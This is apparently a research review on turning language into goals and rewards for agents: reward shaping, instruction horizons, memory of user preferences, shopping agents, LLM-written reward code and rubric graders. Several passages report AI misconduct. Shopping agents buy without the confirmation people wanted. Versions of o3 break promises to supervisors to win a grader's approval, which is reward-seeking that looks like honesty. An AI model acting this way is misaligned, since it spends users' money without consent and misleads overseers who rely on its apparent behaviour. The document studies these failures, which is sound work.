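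How an agent uses language also affects what it can carry over to new environments. Abel and colleagues proved that a task may have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. "Come back the same way" means the same thing in every building, but a robot that stores the instruction only as a reward function may not be able to reuse that function in another building.

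### The same goal in a different form

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, offer a way to decide whether two agents have the same goal. They borrow from linguistics the distinction between a sentence's form (syntax) and its meaning (semantics). "Rex chased the neighbor's cat" and "The neighbor's cat was chased by Rex" have the same meaning but different forms. Abel and Ho propose that an agent's reward function is the form of its goal and a ranking of policies from better to worse is the meaning, so two reward functions that rank all policies the same way express the same goal.

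Under this definition, potential-based shaping changes an agent's rewards without changing its goal. In the corridor example, the robot with the final-state recogniser and the robot with the hint receive different rewards along the way but have the same goal. The robot that has learned to dislike the green corridor has a different goal.

The form still matters because some forms are easier to learn or plan from. Abel and Ho compare the goals of eating out less and cooking at home more. The two goals mean nearly the same thing, but the second is easier to plan from because it is easier to think of one dish than of every restaurant to avoid.

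Abel and Ho also describe a 2023 result by Michael Bowling and colleagues, who worked out exactly when a Markov reward can represent a preference between policies. The preference has to meet the four conditions of standard utility theory, which require choices to be consistent with each other, and a fifth condition about timing. Whether a reward can express a person's goals therefore depends on whether their preferences meet these conditions.

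Two robots can also share a best policy but rank the other policies differently. The robot with a preference against the green corridor and the robot whose recogniser receives the whole path both choose blue. If someone blocks the blue corridor, the first robot takes the green one, which is still worth 0.529, while the second can no longer earn any reward and so has no reason to move. The instruction doesn't specify which behaviour the speaker would want. A sentence usually gives only part of a ranking, and the designer's choice of method determines the rest, often without anyone noticing.

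### People writing goals and rewards

Rani and colleagues also tested whether people find it easier to specify a task by its goal or by a reward function. Fifteen people watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car picking up a passenger. They specified the behaviour in each video once as a goal, by listing facts that should be true at the end, and once as a reward function, by scoring combinations of facts and actions. The researchers expected goals to be easier to get right, and ran two follow-ups when the results suggested otherwise.

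| Version of the study | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Main study (15 people) | 18% | 47% |
| Videos also showed when a fact stopped being true (5 people) | 73% | 67% |
| Suitcase task only, with scores for facts alone (15 people) | 67% | 67% |

The most common mistake with goals was to include something that was true only partway through the task. For example, people listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" even though the robot put it down at the end, which made the goal impossible to achieve. This mistake matters less with rewards, because a small reward for holding the suitcase does little harm if delivering it earns more.

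Even so, most people preferred goals. In the main study, 87% found them easier to specify, and writing rewards took about 80% longer and felt like more work. In a separate test, 15 other people chose which of three videos matched a given specification. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards.

The study is small, and none of the participants wrote a sentence to direct the robot. But their mistakes suggest a problem for programs that turn sentences into lists of facts that should be true at the end. Ordinary descriptions mix the outcome with the steps towards it, so such a program would have to separate the two or use a form of goal that can include both.

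### What would settle the question

Whether the three uses differ in kind depends partly on how the agent will use what it learns. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a precise test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Evidence is good enough for a purpose if all the reward functions that fit the evidence lead to the same result for that purpose.

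The corridor sentence might mean that the speaker dislikes the green corridor by 0.2, or that they like the blue one by 0.2. Either way, the robot takes the blue corridor on today's errand, because blue is worth more than green (0.590 to 0.529 in the first case, 0.790 to 0.729 in the second). But if another floor also has a white corridor that takes 4 steps, a robot that has learned to dislike green takes the white corridor, worth 0.729, while one that has learned to like blue takes the blue corridor, worth 0.790. So the sentence is enough for one errand in a known building, but not for choosing routes on a new floor.

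Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited evidence of several kinds, including demonstrations and comparisons, but not sentences. The same analysis of sentences would show whether instructions and expressions of preference rule out the same reward functions. If each ruled out some that the other didn't, an agent would learn more about the reward from both than from either alone. If they ruled out exactly the same ones, they would differ only in how the designer uses the result.

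The theory assumes that people behave as they do in the model, so experiments would also be needed. Existing experiments can't be compared directly because AGILE, LEARN and FlightPref differ in their tasks, training data and network inputs. Researchers could compare the three uses fairly by giving three agents the same sentences and the same information about the path, and having each agent use the sentences in a different way. They would then test all three agents on the original errand, on the same errand with a corridor blocked, and on a new floor.

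In the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, the agents didn't know where the goal was until they first reached it, so a hint describing the route may have helped them by pointing to the reward, by showing a safe way to get there, or both. Researchers could separate these effects by telling some agents exactly where the goal is before training starts. If hints still made those agents learn faster, the benefit would have to come from the information about the route, which a system that treats language only as evidence about reward would not capture.

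## Whether an instruction applies once or reveals a lasting preference

A robot told to "Take the blue corridor to the red table" could apply the instruction to one errand or avoid the green corridor from then on. The narrow reading is safe because the robot does only what the person asked, but it learns almost nothing, and the person has to give directions again on the next trip. The broad reading saves them from repeating the directions if they dislike the green corridor. But if they mentioned the blue corridor only because someone had just mopped the green one, the robot will keep making detours for a preference they never had.

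Researchers have disagreed about whether an agent should risk reading too much into an instruction or too little. Jeon and colleagues treat every instruction as evidence about what a person values in general. Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan warned in 2020 that robots can go wrong by assuming that people are trying to teach them, and that it is safer to assume people aren't. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) proposes letting the agent decide case by case. People choose their words differently when they expect an agent to act alone for a long time, so the agent can use their wording to judge how far to generalise.

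### A guide and a tourist

In the paper's example, a guide helps a tourist pick mushrooms. A green mushroom is worth 2, a red one 0 and a blue one −2. Spots add 1, stripes subtract 1 and a solid colour adds nothing, so the nine possible mushrooms range from 3 (spotted green) to −3 (striped blue). Each patch contains three different mushrooms, and the tourist picks one. The guide knows what every feature is worth but sees only the first patch. The tourist may later visit other patches without the guide.

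The guide can give the tourist either one instruction or one description. With an instruction, such as "take the spotted red mushroom", the guide tells the tourist what to do. A literal-minded tourist takes that mushroom if it is there and otherwise picks at random. With a description, such as "green is worth 2", the guide says what is good or bad without naming an action. The description applies in any patch, but it may not identify the best mushroom in the one the guide can see.

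The horizon, H, is the number of decisions the agent will make on the strength of one utterance, which here means the number of patches the tourist visits. A helpful guide gives each utterance this value:

value = (1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in later patches

With H = 1, only the visible patch counts. With H = 4, it counts for a quarter.

Suppose the visible patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a solid blue one (−2). With the researchers' model of a literal tourist, who usually but not always picks what seems best, four possible utterances have these values:

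| What the guide says | This patch (H = 1) | Average later patch | Value if H = 2 | Value if H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red mushroom" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spots are worth 1" | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.33 | 1.28 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

If a tourist visits only one patch, the instruction is best because it leads straight to the best mushroom. But only a third of all patches contain a spotted red mushroom, so the instruction is of little use later. If the tourist visits two patches, the guide does best to warn about blue, which helps both now and later. If the tourist visits four, the guide does best to talk about green, even though nothing green is in sight.

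Sumers and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated guides in all 84 possible patches. With H = 1, instructions earned an average of 1.75, the highest possible. At long horizons, simulated guides that could use either form used only descriptions. With five mushrooms in each patch instead of three, instructions had a bigger advantage at short horizons, because a single description is less likely to pick out the best of five.

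The comparison depends on a mushroom's value being a simple sum. Sumers and colleagues note that instructions may still be better for preferences that no ordinary reward can express, such as wanting the robot to come back the way it went.

### A listener that infers the horizon

A real agent usually doesn't know what horizon the speaker has in mind. Sumers and colleagues therefore built a pragmatic listener that infers the horizon and the preferences together:

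P(θ | u, patch) ∝ sum over H of [P(u | θ, patch, H) × P(H) × P(θ)]

Here u is the utterance and θ is the list of feature values. The listener applies Bayes' rule, as in FlightPref, but to every combination of feature values and horizon, and then sums the results over all horizons.

The four utterances in the table show how wording can reveal the horizon, H. Suppose, for simplicity, that the listener already knows the feature values, that H is either 1 or 4 with equal odds, and that these four utterances are the only options. If a guide chooses the best utterance as reliably as the researchers estimate people do, it says "take the spotted red mushroom" 55% of the time when H = 1 and 10% of the time when H = 4. A listener who hears this should be about 84% sure that the guide was thinking only of this patch, while one who hears "green is worth 2" should be 97% sure that the guide was thinking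 further ahead.

The inferred horizon then determines what the listener learns about the values. If the guide has a short horizon, the listener learns only that the spotted red mushroom is the best of three, while a long horizon would suggest that spots or red caps are good in general. The listener weights these conclusions by how likely each horizon is. FlightPref's α, the weight on referring to today's flight, is related, but it didn't vary with the wording.

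### What people chose to say

To test the model, Sumers and colleagues had online participants play the guide. Each advised 28 tourists, whose itineraries showed one, two or four patches. Participants used drop-down menus to choose one of nine instructions or one of 16 descriptions, and got no feedback on what the tourists picked. After screening, 2,772 utterances from 99 people remained.

Almost everyone used both forms. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting a single patch and descriptions for the rest, as the model predicts. The researchers then gave the utterances to several listeners and calculated the average reward each would earn across all possible patches, where picking at random would earn 0. They also let each listener keep learning by trial and error, and measured its regret, the total reward it lost over 25 picks compared with always choosing the best mushroom.

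| How the listener interprets the words | Average future reward | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No words at all | – | 12.14 |
| Literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the true H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener that inferred the horizon earned slightly more than the one given the true horizon, probably because people didn't follow the theory exactly. Someone advising a tourist with four patches to visit may still have been thinking mainly of the first. When the listeners could also learn from experience, the one given the true horizon did slightly better.

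Both fixed assumptions did worse than inferring the horizon. A listener that always assumed H = 1 gained only 0.04 over the literal one, while inferring the horizon gained 0.15. Always assuming H = 4 seems to have done little harm here, at 0.91, but two-thirds of the tourists were visiting more than one patch. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated a harder case in which every speaker cared only about the visible patch. Listeners that assumed a longer horizon then overgeneralised and did worse than a literal listener. So interpreting an instruction broadly can be worse than taking it literally if most speakers mean only the case in front of them.

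The experiment probably makes the horizon easier to infer than in ordinary conversation. The researchers told participants how many patches each tourist would visit, and that a tourist who couldn't find the named mushroom would pick at random. The menus also labelled the two forms "instruct" and "teach". Someone talking to a booking agent may not know whether the agent will reuse the request, so their wording may be weak evidence of how far they want it to apply.

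### True descriptions and useful exaggerations

The model assumes that speakers care only about the tourist's reward and not about the truth, so they should often exaggerate. In the example patch, "spots are worth 2" is false, but at a horizon of H = 2 it has a value of 0.81, compared with 0.73 for the best of the four utterances in the table. A tourist who hears that spots are worth 1 still picks another mushroom about 9% of the time, while one who hears the exaggeration very rarely does.

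Participants hardly ever exaggerated. When they gave descriptions, they almost always chose true ones, even where a false one would have earned the tourist more. (The researchers had excluded anyone who gave too many false answers on check questions, which may have contributed, although the alternative in those questions was the opposite of the truth and not an exaggeration.)

This made the listener too suspicious of descriptions. When someone said that spots were worth 1, it also considered values such as 2 quite plausible. Compared with a literal reading, its reasoning raised the average reward by 0.42 on the 1,203 instructions and lowered it by 0.07 on the 1,569 descriptions. A listener that reasoned about instructions but took descriptions literally would have averaged about 0.98 on the same utterances, instead of 0.94. That estimate benefits from hindsight, but it suggests that designers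 should build agents that believe what people say about their preferences and work out what their instructions imply.

### OpenAI's rule for one-off requests

Many language-model assistants now keep a memory of earlier conversations, so the companies that build them have to decide how broadly to read a request. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret their specific instructions, so that they can use good judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

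OpenAI argues in its new Model Spec that a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in situations people didn't foresee (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). It also warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own. For example, if a user asks for help with an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret sending it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made.

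Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should not store a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The model should also keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. For unclear, sensitive or costly actions, the model should state its assumption or ask. For instance, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed.

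This is close to assuming H = 1 for every instruction, which gave up most of the benefit in the mushroom experiment. But OpenAI has better reasons for caution than a mushroom guide, because an assistant may reuse a false memory in hundreds of conversations, and a user who wants an instruction to last can say "always". The harder cases are requests that people would want the assistant to remember but don't think to mark as lasting. The Spec's examples may not help much with these. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI also says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

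### From forgetting preferences to overusing them

Early tests of assistants' memory focused on forgetting. PrefEval, which *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) introduced, contains 1,000 preferences, each paired with a later question, on everyday topics such as restaurants and fitness. Testers put unrelated conversation between the two, up to about 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) in all, and check whether the model still respects the preference without a reminder. The ten models in the original test often failed to respect it in long conversations, although training on the dataset helped. Those models are now old, but *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that even capable models still did much worse when the conversation was longer or the preference less explicit, and that they had further difficulty applying a preference to a new kind of situation.

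Tests like PrefEval can't detect when a model applies a preference where it shouldn't, because the right answer always follows the preference. The survey *Always-On Agents* (June 2026) criticises preference tests for treating stronger adherence as always better, even though an agent that runs for months may apply a preference too widely or after it has lapsed. Some newer tests include cases where the model should leave a preference aside. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), the model has to decide whether to ignore a remembered preference, let it support the answer or let it dominate the answer. *PairPref* (2026) changes only the situation and keeps the preference and request the same, so a model can't succeed by always following the preference or always ignoring it.

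In these tests, assistants often generalise too far. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) gave an assistant a user's preferences about how it should work with them, which differed between personal and work settings. When the assistant kept its notes in files, it carried the preference from one setting over to the other in 26.9% of the pairs tested. For example, one user asked it in a personal conversation to take one task at a time, but wanted topics organised at work. With three of the four underlying models, the assistant kept taking one task at a time at work in every repeat. The notes did help it keep up when a preference changed over time, but it had trouble learning that different preferences can apply in different settings.

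The error can also happen earlier, when the system writes the memory. The checks for *MemBubble* (2026) include a user who once says "rewrite this snippet in ANSI C" (an old standard version of the C programming language). If the system records that the user prefers examples in ANSI C, the memory is wrong, even though it comes from something they really said. After that, the system can't recognize it as a single request unless the original conversation is still available.

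### Proposals that the user never accepted

An assistant can treat its own suggestions as the user's preferences. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining all cold sales pitches without asking. The user accepts in one version of the history and changes the subject in another. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user accepted the arrangement, but ask if the user changed the subject.

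The researchers counted a pair as correct only if the assistant got both cases right, so an assistant that always acts or always asks scores 0. Across four language models and several memory systems, the best score was 23%. They also tested arrangements that the user had accepted only for certain situations. The best score on those was 43%, when the model was given the full conversation history instead of a processed memory. The models were small and inexpensive, and larger models may do better.

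More information sometimes led to more mistakes. When one model, Qwen, could also see the text of the assistant's proposals through a memory system called Mem0, it carried out proposals the user had ignored 53% of the time, up from 26%. Recording whether the user had accepted each proposal helped much more than recording the proposal alone. With this label, Qwen's score on the accepted and ignored pairs rose from 9% to 34%, but it still often failed to act correctly even when it had the relevant fact in plain words.

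*HabitusMem* (2026) uses a similar remedy for preferences. Each memory records a fact about the user, where it applies and whether it still holds. If a user withdraws a preference, the system keeps it and marks it as withdrawn. In one of the paper's test cases, several of the answer choices rephrase the withdrawn preference. An assistant couldn't recognise these if it had deleted the preference, and might choose them if it had kept the preference without the mark.

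### When an agent should ask before buying

An agent that can spend money also has to decide what a preference authorises it to do. Suppose a shopper dislikes stiff, narrow shoes, and a shopping agent finds a wide, discounted pair in the right style. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, argue that a good match alone doesn't justify buying the shoes without asking. They say the decision also depends on whether the product information settles the shopper's concern, whether the shopper can return the shoes, how the price compares with what they usually pay, and whether the purchase is really urgent. They cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete the purchase on its own.

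Shimizu and colleagues tested 16 language models on clothes shopping and hotel booking. They started with a purchase in which every factor favoured buying, and usually changed one factor at a time. Fifteen people read the same cases, imagined being the shopper, and chose between "don't buy", "confirm first" and "buy automatically". Most of their answers were "confirm first". The models often bought when these people would have wanted them to stop, sometimes after reporting that information needed for the decision was missing. In a follow-up where the only problem was a seller without ratings, three Gemini models bought in 0% to 27% of cases, while the models that bought most often did so in at least 93%.

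The prompt told the models that the user didn't want to be disturbed unless necessary, which can be read narrowly or broadly. The researchers tried five versions of the user's standing instruction, from "buy only if certain" to "just buy the best match", with each of the 16 models, making 80 set-ups. For each person, they compared the set-up that best matched that person's answers with a simple program trained on 30 to 40 of those answers. The program did better, predicting the person's other answers correctly 79% of the time at the median, with a range of 61% to 93%. What it learned about clothes didn't carry over to hotels. One short sentence therefore seems a poor way to say how much an agent may do, at least when that sentence has to cover every purchase. A user could write a longer instruction, but the study didn't test that.

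The simplest alternative is to ask every time. A set of rules for testing airline agents, reprinted in *ReIn* (2026), requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit "yes" before it books or changes anything. If the agent wrongly assumes a lasting preference for JetBlue, the traveller can say "no" before it buys the ticket. The agent can therefore generalise broadly in its suggestions with less risk. But the traveller has to check every booking, and people who confirm many routine actions may stop reading the details carefully.

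### What would settle how far to generalise

How far an agent should generalise an instruction depends on how likely the preference is to last and how much trouble a mistake would cause. As in Dong and colleagues' rule for asking questions, the agent should weigh the trouble of asking against the risk of guessing wrong. Suppose that booking an aisle seat without asking saves the traveller 1 unit of trouble if the choice is right, and that changing a wrong seat causes 5 units. The agent then needs to be more than 83% sure that an earlier request still applies. For the font in a draft, where a wrong guess causes about as much trouble as a right one saves, a little over 50% is enough.

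The mushroom experiment can't show how often real requests still apply later, because the researchers decided how many patches each tourist would visit. A better test would collect requests that people make to an assistant in their own words and, when a similar situation came up later, have the assistant ask whether the earlier request should apply before acting. This would show how often "book me an aisle seat" reflects a lasting preference, and whether "I like aisle seats" is a more reliable sign of one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collects related evidence by having users compare replies that use their memories in different ways, and trains a reward model on those judgments.

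The researchers could also tell half of the participants that the assistant will remember what they say. If those people switched from instructions to descriptions, as the mushroom guides did for tourists with more patches to visit, agents could infer a good deal from the form of a request about how long it is meant to apply. If both groups used the same words, agents could infer little about this from the wording, and would have to ask or wait for the person to repeat the request.

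## Whether a description may change what counts as success

A designer has to decide how a request may change the agent's reward. The request can define the whole reward. It can add bonuses that cancel out over an attempt, which may speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Or it can add rewards that don't cancel out, so that a different policy becomes the best one. Reward code written by a language model can do any of these, often with no indication of which.

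Suppose a robot earns 30 for delivering a box and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes 6 steps and crosses two yellow danger tiles, and a detour takes 10 steps. The robot can also turn the job down and score 0. Its user says, "Avoid the yellow tiles." With no discounting, and a potential of zero at the start and end, the designer's choice has these effects:

| What the designer does with the sentence | Direct route | Detour | Robot's choice | Robot's choice if the detour is closed |
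|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 24 | 20 | Direct | Direct |
| Adds bonuses that cancel | 24 | 20 | Direct | Direct |
| Adds a penalty of 5 per yellow tile | 14 | 20 | Detour | Direct |
| Adds a penalty of 20 per yellow tile | −16 | 20 | Detour | Turns the job down |

Both penalties fit the sentence. With the small one, the robot avoids yellow tiles when it has a reasonable alternative, while the large one in effect forbids them. Whoever writes the reward has to choose the size of the penalty, even when the writer is a language model.

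### From a sentence to reward code

Most of these systems work in a loop. The designer gives a language model a task description and the parts of the simulator's code that show what the reward can measure, such as the position of a robot's hand. The model writes a reward function as a short program, and an agent trains on it. The model then receives a report on how the training went and revises the program.

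Early systems limited what the model could write. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, had one language model describe the requested motion by filling in a template, and another turn that description into numbers for a preset formula:

R = −(w₁n(r₁) + w₂n(r₂) + …)

Each r is the gap between what the robot is doing and a target, such as its body height minus the desired height. The function n turns the gap into a penalty, and w is the weight on that penalty. A planning program then worked out the movements, so the robot needed no training and the user could correct it immediately. The system reliably handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which the model called ready-made skills. The words defined the whole reward, but only using terms that engineers had chosen beforehand.

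*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) lets the model write the reward code freely. On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, agents trained on this code did about as well as, or better than, agents trained on rewards written by experts. The paper's subtitle describes the method as reward shaping, but nothing restricts the code to differences of potentials, so the shaping theorem's guarantee does not apply.

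The researchers also told a simulated four-legged robot to lie down. It learned to do so, but the user wanted its body the other way up. After the user explained this, the model rewrote the reward, and a newly trained robot lay down as the user wanted. Both robots did what the original instruction asked, because it hadn't specified which way up the body should be. The user's comment settled that, and so changed what counted as success.

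### Eureka's separate measure of success

The best-known system of this kind is Eureka (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which uses GPT-4 to write 16 reward functions from the task description and the simulator's code. Eureka trains an agent on each reward function that runs and picks the one whose agent did best. GPT-4 then receives that function, with a summary of how the value of each part changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. In five separate runs of five rounds each, Eureka can generate 400 reward functions per task.

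To decide which agent did best, Eureka uses a fitness function F that the benchmark's designers had already written. It searches for the reward R that makes this as large as possible:

F(policy trained on R)

On the 20 tasks for two robot hands, F measures whether the robot succeeded. If GPT-4 misunderstands the description and rewards the wrong thing, the resulting agent scores low on F and Eureka drops that reward. The description therefore helps Eureka find a reward that is easy to learn from, but F defines the task. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), classes Eureka's reward code as language that defines success. That is true of the reward each agent trains on, but Eureka uses F to choose between rewards.

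Eureka's rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of 29 tasks. Some of the better ones had little in common with the experts' rewards, and a few were negatively correlated with them. This is good evidence that a language model can write useful rewards when somebody can already measure success, but much weaker evidence that it can do so when nobody can.

Ma and colleagues recognise that F may not fully match what people want. In one experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid learning to run and described what to improve. GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly, so in this case the description did change what counted as success. This humanoid ran a little more slowly than the one trained on Eureka's original best reward, but its gait was steadier. A large majority of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred the steadier one.

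### A fixed task and a sentence about how to do it

In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) deliberately let a user's words change which policy is best, while keeping the original task. The designer supplies a fixed task reward. In Rescue World, a simulated disaster zone, the robot earns 30 points for each delivery of food or medical supplies and loses 1 per step. The user adds requests about how to do the job. One request is about the order of subtasks, and says that after a delivery the robot should fetch the same type of supply again if any is left. The other is about single actions, and says that the robot should avoid yellow danger zones while delivering.

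GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, writes a separate extra reward for each request:

reward for a subtask = task reward earned during it + extra(previous subtask, state, new subtask)

reward for an action = reward for progress on the subtask + extra(state, subtask, action)

The extra reward for subtasks must depend on the previous subtask because the state doesn't always show what it was. An ordinary reward depends only on the state and action, so it can't express the request about fetching the same type of supply or the earlier instruction to come back the same way. Qian and colleagues prove that their two-level rewards can express requests that ordinary ones can't, although an ordinary reward could also express this request if the state recorded the previous subtask.

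The researchers compared their method with two baselines. One used only the task reward. In the other, GPT-4o received the requests together and wrote a single ordinary reward, with no information about subtasks. For both kinds of written reward, GPT-4o produced 24 candidates per environment. The system discarded invalid code and agents that didn't complete the task, but it didn't check whether the code matched the requests. For the final evaluation, the researchers wrote their own rewards for following the requests and counted how many of the remaining agents earned the maximum.

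| Environment and requests | Task reward only | Single written reward | Two-level written rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World: finish one type of supply first, and avoid danger zones while delivering | 0% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Household: alternate between apples and eggs, and keep away from a stool when handling eggs | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen: chop tomatoes, then onions, then lettuce | 0% | 10% | 92.9% |

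These percentages leave out the candidates that failed earlier. The 69.2% for Rescue World appears to be nine agents out of 13, so only about nine of the 24 candidates led to an agent that did the job and followed both requests.

In the kitchen experiment, a single reward can express the chopping order, and one that the researchers wrote by hand worked every time. But GPT-4o had to work out from coordinates whether the robot was chopping an onion, and it usually got this wrong. The two-level version had a subtask called "Chop Onion". Dividing the task into named subtasks therefore made the reward easier to write, even though the division wasn't necessary.

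Qian and colleagues published code in which one reward for Rescue World was meant to give a bonus when the robot picked up the type of supply it last delivered. GPT-4o had no variable for the last delivery, so it set the value to −1, with a comment that it was "to be inferred from context". No supply has the number −1, so the robot can never earn the bonus. The program runs without an error, but half of the user's request has no effect.

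In the household task, a single reward treats the last item delivered as an apple whenever there is an apple in the sink. Once the robot has delivered an apple, the program always rewards it for fetching an egg next, even if it has just delivered an egg. The single rewards also made the robot worse at avoiding the stool, with an average penalty of 35.2, compared with 23.4 for agents trained without any words.

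Thirty participants read the requests, watched videos of agents that had completed the task, and rated how well each agent had followed the requests, from 1 to 5. The two-level method averaged 4.76 for keeping to one type of supply, compared with 2.42 for the single reward, and 4.47 for the chopping order, compared with 1.70. The two methods had similar ratings for avoiding danger zones, since the state already shows whether the robot is carrying something.

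The researchers, however, divided the requests between the two levels themselves, and they decided roughly how much the preference should count, which the user's sentence left open. They had found that how readily the robot alternated between apples and eggs depended heavily on the size of the reward. They therefore told GPT-4o how many steps a subtask could take, and that the bonus should clearly outweigh the penalty for those steps but stay below the task reward. In the published example, GPT-4o set the bonus at 8, compared with 10 for putting an item in the sink.

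### Rubrics and the models that grade with them

Code is a poor way to score open-ended work such as a letter or a research summary. A designer can instead write a list of criteria in plain language, called a rubric, and have a language model grade each attempt against it. This approach builds on work from the early 2020s. Tayal and colleagues point to Constitutional AI, which showed that models could judge outputs against written principles. In 2023, Minae Kwon and colleagues had a language model reward agents according to a user's description of good behaviour.

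With a rubric, the reward is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

where g is 1 if the grader thinks the attempt meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the number of points for that criterion.

With a rubric, the designer doesn't have to find a variable for every criterion, but success in training is then whatever the grader accepts. Suppose a rubric for refund emails gives 5 points for the correct amount, 3 for stating the deadline and 2 for politeness. A polite email with the correct amount but no deadline earns 7. A polite email with the deadline but the wrong amount should earn 5, and earns 10 if the grader misses the mistake. If the grader misses it more than 40% of the time, the email with the wrong amount earns more on average, and training favours it.

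A model may learn to aim for the grader's approval instead of what the rubric describes. This is hard to detect, because both aims lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies tasks that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

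The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, whichever side the leadership was on. The researchers found a similar trend with harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader against users and developers more often as training went on, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

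To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. The documents may have side effects, though, since both sets made the earlier version of o3 break fewer promises, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. The results also come from training without safety measures, so they don't show how the released o3 would behave.

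Even so, they show a problem for rubrics. The later version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only this result might conclude that the model had learned to be honest, when its honesty depended largely on what it thought would score well. Even if a rubric expresses the designer's intentions perfectly and the grader applies it without mistakes, the model can learn to do whatever the grader rewards.

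### Disagreement over the end of reward engineering

Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue in *The End of Reward Engineering* that writing rewards by hand is becoming obsolete, especially for teams of agents. They think a description preserves more of what people mean than a weighted sum does. Weights tuned for two robots may fail for 20, but a request to work fast without collisions makes sense for either number. Language models can also revise a reward when agents find a way to exploit it, and people who can't read code can discuss and approve a goal stated in words.

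Their main evidence is weaker than it looks. Eureka needed a hand-written measure of success for every task in its main results. They also cite the training of reasoning models on verifiable rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. But a program can often check such an answer without interpreting any description of what people want, so the success of that training is little evidence about vague goals like working together smoothly.

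Approving a goal in words also has limited value, because the agent trains on the code rather than the words. A user who approved the request to fetch the same type of supply again would have had no reason to suspect that the agent could never earn the bonus for it.

Su and colleagues acknowledge that a model can write a plausible but unsafe reward, that "agents should cooperate" can mean many things, and that the field has no standard measure of whether behaviour matches a description. They also praise CARD, a system that saves time by having a language model judge sample behaviour instead of training an agent on every revised reward. But if the judging model misreads the description in the same way as the model that wrote the reward code, the mistake can survive every revision. Eureka's separate measure of success would probably catch it.

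The review *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more cautious. It argues that designing rewards still takes work with better models, but that the work is now generating, testing and choosing between them. A system that tries 20 rewards for 10,000 steps each and then trains the final agent for 100,000 steps has used 300,000 steps, although published comparisons may count only the last 100,000. The time people spend rewriting prompts and watching videos is also part of the work.

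The review distinguishes five kinds of evidence that a reward is trustworthy:

| Kind of evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Format | The system can read the code |
| Execution | The code runs on real situations without errors |
| Semantic | The reward rises and falls with what the description asks for |
| Behavioural | An agent trained to maximise the reward behaves as intended |
| Structural | The reward has a property that someone can prove, such as leaving the best policy unchanged |

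The Rescue World reward with the −1 passes on format and execution but fails on meaning. A potential that rewards entirely the wrong thing also fails on meaning, but it can still pass on structure.

The review also warns that language models are better at deciding whether something should raise or lower the reward than at deciding by how much. An added reward term 100 times as large as the task reward can effectively replace the task. And if a system keeps choosing rewards by testing them in the same few situations, the rewards it chooses may suit only those situations.

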